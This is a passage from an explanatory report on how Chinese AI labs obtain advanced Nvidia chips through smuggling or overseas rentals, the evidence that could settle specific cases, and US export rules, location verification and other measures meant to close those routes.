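Running the racks is harder. Training K3 would have needed 28 to 42 of them, all liquid-cooled and working together for weeks. A foreign cloud company can call Nvidia when something breaks, while a data center with smuggled racks has to find parts and expertise elsewhere. This difficulty is a better reason than the racks' size or weight to think Moonshot trained K3 abroad, and it fits what Kratsios said about Thailand.

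The GB match for V4-Pro slightly weakens the case for smuggling, but The Information's report is still the only specific account of how DeepSeek got its chips. The chip type and date for Ling-3.1-flash both suggest renting, but neither is strong evidence. The B200 or B300 matches for V4-Flash and M3 are consistent with either route, because both smuggled and rented supplies of those chips are well documented.

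### What evidence would settle it?

To settle a case, investigators would need to show which machines trained the model and where they were at the time. A signed lease would help if it named the lab, the site, the chip type and the dates. Payment records and the operator's usage logs could show that the lab used the machines. Network logs could show engineers in China connecting to a foreign site, but the lab might have been using that site to serve customers rather than to train the model.

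The lab's own training logs would be better evidence. They often record the machines' names, and sometimes each GPU's identification number. They also usually record the seed, which DePue recovered from the weights. If a leaked log had the same unusual seed as K3, it would almost certainly come from K3's training. A match on a common seed such as 42 would prove much less.

Nvidia or a server maker could then trace the machines to their first buyer, as Gigabyte did with the Shanghai equipment. But serial numbers alone aren't enough. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites a 2024 investigation that found smugglers had copied serial numbers from servers already in China and put them on other machines before an inspection. An investigator would need to read the identification numbers electronically from working chips.

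The most useful records on DeepSeek would be from the winter of 2025–26. Proof that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells in a Chinese data center would confirm the smuggling allegation. A lease for about 2,000 GB200s outside China during those months would seriously weaken the allegation for V4-Pro.

A Thai operator's contracts and usage logs from the spring of 2026 could confirm or refute the main claim about Moonshot's K3. The original Qingyang contract and bank transfers could settle the dispute over the filings, but they wouldn't show how Moonshot trained K3. Stan reports that Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Reporters found Nscale's contract with ByteDance through Nscale's application to list in New York, and Moonshot's application could reveal its suppliers.

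Investigators would first need a lead on MiniMax and Ant Group, such as the name of a data center operator or server supplier. The two companies could also answer the question by publishing where they trained M3 and Ling-3.1-flash and who owned the chips.

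## What would close each route, and what has been done?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against both routes on 19 November 2026 by requiring licenses for chips that would serve large Chinese customers abroad, and for most sales of advanced chips to five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion. The new rule could stop most large rentals that companies arrange openly. Hidden buyers are harder to stop because they already lie about where the chips are going. Electronic location checks would help find smuggled chips, but they can't show who is using a chip over a network.

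### How the new rule restricts renting

BIS had long treated computing time as outside its export rules, so the new rule controls the chips that go into a data center rather than the service it sells. Morrison Foerster explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

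"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to define advanced chips. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is about 333 B200s, or 42 eight-GPU servers. The limit seems to apply to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined. The Nanjing lab in the earlier example wanted 2,000 B200s, six times the limit. DePue's best estimates for all five training runs are also above it.

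A lab could stay under the limit by using fewer chips for longer. With 333 Blackwells, MiniMax-M3 would have taken about three to five months to train instead of two to three, which a lab might accept. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have taken one to two years.

A lab could also try renting 300 B200s at each of several data centers. To prevent this, BIS counts data centers together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Training one model across several sites would probably link them. Running separate experiments at each site might not, so small rentals could still support much of a lab's other work.

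The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator bought servers for local customers and later gave a Chinese lab access to them, the change of use could require a license, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

### What happens to existing leases?

Existing leases can continue for now. A data center already over the limit when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the 90 days as applying to pending or ongoing chip sales, but the clause that Morrison Foerster cites concerns computing services. Shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions.

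Losing future supplies would seriously hurt a growing neocloud, which needs new chips to compete, but it would matter less to an operator that already has every server it needs for a five-year lease. It is unclear what else BIS could do if such an operator carried on without a license.

Operators also don't know how to comply. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report in which a cloud executive complained that the lack of guidance on applying for the license had caused "sheer chaos in the region".

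The way the government made the rule may be partly to blame. BIS issued it without the usual notice and public comment, although it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

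### What the rule on renting would miss

The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows. US export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by refusing to ask questions. BIS also requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. A lab could still rent through a company that hides its connection to China, just as smugglers buy through pass-through companies. If that company's documents were convincing, the supplier might have no reason to be suspicious.

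There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos a social media user sees. This helps companies such as ByteDance, which need many GPUs for their ordinary business. But the same GPUs can train a language model. An operator that doesn't read its customer's files would have trouble telling which job the chips were doing, though the pattern of use might give it some idea.

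The rule can't affect rentals inside China in the same way, because the operators there already got their chips despite US export controls. The server owner in the disputed Moonshot filings, for example, would have little reason to ask BIS for a license.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over chip rentals. It would add remote access to the activities the department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The department could then require a license for a lab in Shenzhen to use a B200 in Johor, even if nobody had moved or sold the chip.

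This would cover the operator that already has all its servers. It would also make a rule on renting harder to challenge in court, because Congress would have explicitly approved that kind of control. But the act wouldn't ban renting by itself. The Commerce Department would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to restrict, and it would have the same difficulty finding customers who hide their identity.

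The House has passed the bill. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Licenses for Southeast Asia and Nvidia's halt

The second part of the November rule targets hidden buyers. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. That exemption doesn't cover the separate rule on renting, so Oracle could equip a data center in Malaysia for American customers without a license but might need one to equip it for Tencent.

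A BIS official now has to approve these orders, so the seller's compliance staff are no longer the main check. Had this requirement applied in the Supermicro case, someone would have had to explain to the US government why a little-known company needed $2.5 billion of servers.

False leases could still fool a licensing officer, and a buyer can change its plans after getting the license. The equipment in the Shanghai loan records reached Malaysia under an export license, according to Gigabyte, so a license doesn't guarantee that the chips will stay where they should. Smugglers can also use countries outside the five. C4ADS traced some shipments through India. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

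Nvidia has reportedly gone further than the rule requires. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, TechSpot reported on 26 November. Nvidia declined to comment. The Financial Times' sources said the length of the halt would depend on how Nvidia and its partners chose to comply with the new controls.

A complete halt stops hidden buyers from getting new servers through those suppliers, but it also stops lawful customers. It does nothing about the chips already in the region, which could become more valuable to smugglers as new supplies become scarce. The thousands of B300s that went up for sale in November are an obvious risk. Reselling them within Malaysia now generally requires a US license, but a seller willing to help a smuggler might ignore that requirement.

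Nvidia also has a strong reason to resume sales. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, although that includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

### Trackers, audits and electricity meters

US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted by Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a route that doesn't appear in customs records. But smugglers routinely repack servers, so they may find the tracker or leave it behind with the packaging. Investigators also have to choose the right shipment in advance.

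Audits happen after delivery. They can raise an alarm, as Nvidia's count at Megaspeed did, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that inspectors need to turn the machines on.

Better records would help auditors know what to look for. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require companies to notify it whenever they export or re-export a controlled AI chip or transfer its ownership. BIS could then ask the last recorded owner where the chips were. A smuggler could lie or fail to report a sale, but the last recorded owner would have to explain what happened to the chips.

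Malaysia plans to use electricity consumption as another check. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* describes a proposed law that would make data center operators disclose how many AI accelerators they import and how much power they use. If an operator declares 2,000 B200s, the chips should use about 4 megawatts at full load, including cooling. If the whole site uses only 2 megawatts, half of the chips might be missing. This check would easily catch dummy servers, which use no power.

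But 2,000 B200s running at half power could also use about 2 megawatts. Tom's Hardware cites this variation in actual power use and the lack of physical audits as weaknesses of the plan. The check would also miss any chips an operator never declared.

A smuggler could waste electricity to make up the difference. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 B200s had gone to China. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, wasting 2 megawatts for a year would cost about $1.75 million. At the black-market prices reported in 2025, the markup on 1,000 B200s would be about $18 million to $20 million. The smuggler could easily afford the electricity, but would have to keep paying for it.

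Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. This would make it more expensive to keep an empty data center as cover for smuggling.

### How a chip's response time limits where it can be

Location verification checks where a chip is after it has been sold. In October 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a detailed assessment of it by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise said in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), that they looked at inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of electronic geolocation.

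Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and "ping-based" location verification met all four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Nvidia's own tracking software, which Reuters reported on in December 2025, is limited as a check on smugglers because it is optional and they can choose not to install it.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, while the server measures how long this takes. The signature prevents another computer from answering in the chip's place, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.

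Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of response time allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometers:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × response time in milliseconds

For a trusted server in Singapore, the shortest possible response times would be:

| Location of the chip | Approximate distance | Shortest response time |
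| --- | --- | --- |
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Shanghai, China | 3,800 km | 38 ms |

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor responds in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of Singapore, so it can't be in Shenzhen. Real responses take longer than the times in the table, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign the number. A cautious regulator might allow for radio links, which are faster than fiber. That would raise the limit to 150 kilometers per millisecond, but the chip would still have to be within 450 kilometers of Singapore.

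A smuggler can delay a chip's response but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. A fast response can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but a slow one can't prove that it is inside. For example, a response time of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor on a congested network. The regulator could repeat the test and use the fastest result, then send an inspector if the chip never responded quickly enough.

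The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that this approach is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It should work well for Malaysia, which is far from China. It would be less reliable near the Chinese border, where a signal might take less than a millisecond to travel between chips on opposite sides.

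The method depends on keeping each chip's key secret. If smugglers extracted the key, they could use a computer in Johor to sign in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Without it, the computer in Johor would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would take too long.

Smugglers could also disconnect the chip from the internet. Its failure to respond to location checks would then be the warning sign, but only if someone knew that the chip existed and who was supposed to have it. IAPS therefore suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry. Even then, a chip that doesn't respond could be sitting unused in a warehouse, as Nvidia says many of Megaspeed's were, so an inspector would have to go and look.

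### Would location checks be worth the cost?

IAPS found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. CSET compared ping-based checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, using different assumptions about costs and smuggling. In every scenario, ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET still recommends a few physical inspections alongside the ping-based checks, which Feldgoise says have serious limitations.

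Their main benefit would be to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. Investigators would need time to follow up the leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. A system that produced thousands of false alarms could strain those resources further.

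Location checks would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China, since their owners would have no reason to install the software. The checks would be most useful for new chips, if manufacturers included the feature from the start and owners couldn't remove it.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The article raises the questions of whether foreign customers would still trust American chips and whether technical controls can replace enforcement by people. In a law journal note, Shao (2026) argues that the bill is too vague, lacks ways to enforce its requirements, and could harm American chipmakers.

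Supporters say the government wouldn't be able to watch chips in real time. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of a problem. That answers part of the privacy concern, but foreign customers might not want Nvidia to have the data either. This arrangement also leaves much of the monitoring to companies that make money by selling chips.

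### What location checks can't show

A location check can't distinguish a lawful customer from a Chinese lab using the chip remotely. If an engineer in Nanjing logs in to a B200 in Johor, the chip still passes the check because it is in Johor, where it should be.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who uses it and what they use it for. Investigators would need evidence such as the customer's ownership records, payments and login details to find a hidden renter, and information about the workload itself to tell whether a supposed recommender system was really a language model.

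If location checks made smuggling harder, some labs might switch to hidden renting, which wouldn't require anyone to ship a server, bribe an auditor or make a dummy machine. But the lab would depend on a foreign operator and would lose access if anyone discovered the arrangement.

Conversely, restricting foreign cloud access could push some of the demand for rented chips to the black market. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) noted, before the new rule came out, that such restrictions would make it harder for Chinese developers to get powerful chips without importing them. Smugglers probably couldn't replace all of the lost capacity quickly, especially if sellers also faced stricter licensing, but higher prices would give them a reason to try.

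### The cost to Southeast Asia

The rule quickly disrupted Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia. According to the Financial Times' sources, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project, and ByteDance may drop it. Aolani and ByteDance didn't respond to requests for comment.

Aolani could look for other customers, but finding enough could take time because many operators that served the Chinese market are likely to be trying to replace their customers at the same time. Even an operator with no Chinese customers has to wait while Nvidia's halt lasts.

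Supporters of the rule can reply that some of this loss is unavoidable, because the business depended on giving Chinese labs access to chips the US doesn't want them to have. That argument applies to Aolani's ByteDance project, but it doesn't justify delays for a Malaysian hospital or bank that wants a few servers. Clear guidance and quick licenses would reduce those delays without reopening either route.

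### What Chinese companies expect

Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone would have less advanced computing power and that the training schedule for the company's next models would probably suffer. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers around the world, but that it was still assessing the effects.

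Executives are usually reluctant to tell investors that their next product may be late, so Lau's statement is good evidence that Tencent takes the rule seriously. It doesn't show how long any delay will be. Tencent could also keep leasing from Oracle if the US grants a license.

The same story cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Ending all of those rentals would cut that total by about a third, but the rule would probably cut it by less, because the US may grant some licenses, small rentals can continue, and companies will look for other chips.

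### Would tighter rules help Chinese chipmakers?

Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions reduce Chinese labs' access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development. Chinese chipmakers could also gain customers, as Nvidia has warned. If Tencent loses its lease from Oracle, for example, it may spend some of the money on Huawei's chips.

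Tang and Tran (2026) reply in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the decision to allow H200 sales to China helps Chinese companies train frontier models now but doesn't appear to have changed China's push to replace American technology. If Beijing will support its chipmakers either way, the US gains little in the long run by letting Chinese labs use Nvidia's chips.

This is a good reply to the claim that access to American chips will make Beijing give up on developing its own. It is less convincing about money, because Chinese chipmakers' revenue may grow even if Beijing's goals stay the same. How much that helps them depends on whether they can make enough chips to meet the new demand. If factory capacity already limits production, extra orders will mostly raise prices at first.

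The third part of the November rule is meant to keep that bottleneck in place outside China. It makes it harder for chip designers based in restricted countries, or owned by companies there, to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. The rule can't stop China from building more of its own factories, but the US is reportedly considering further limits on chipmaking equipment sales.
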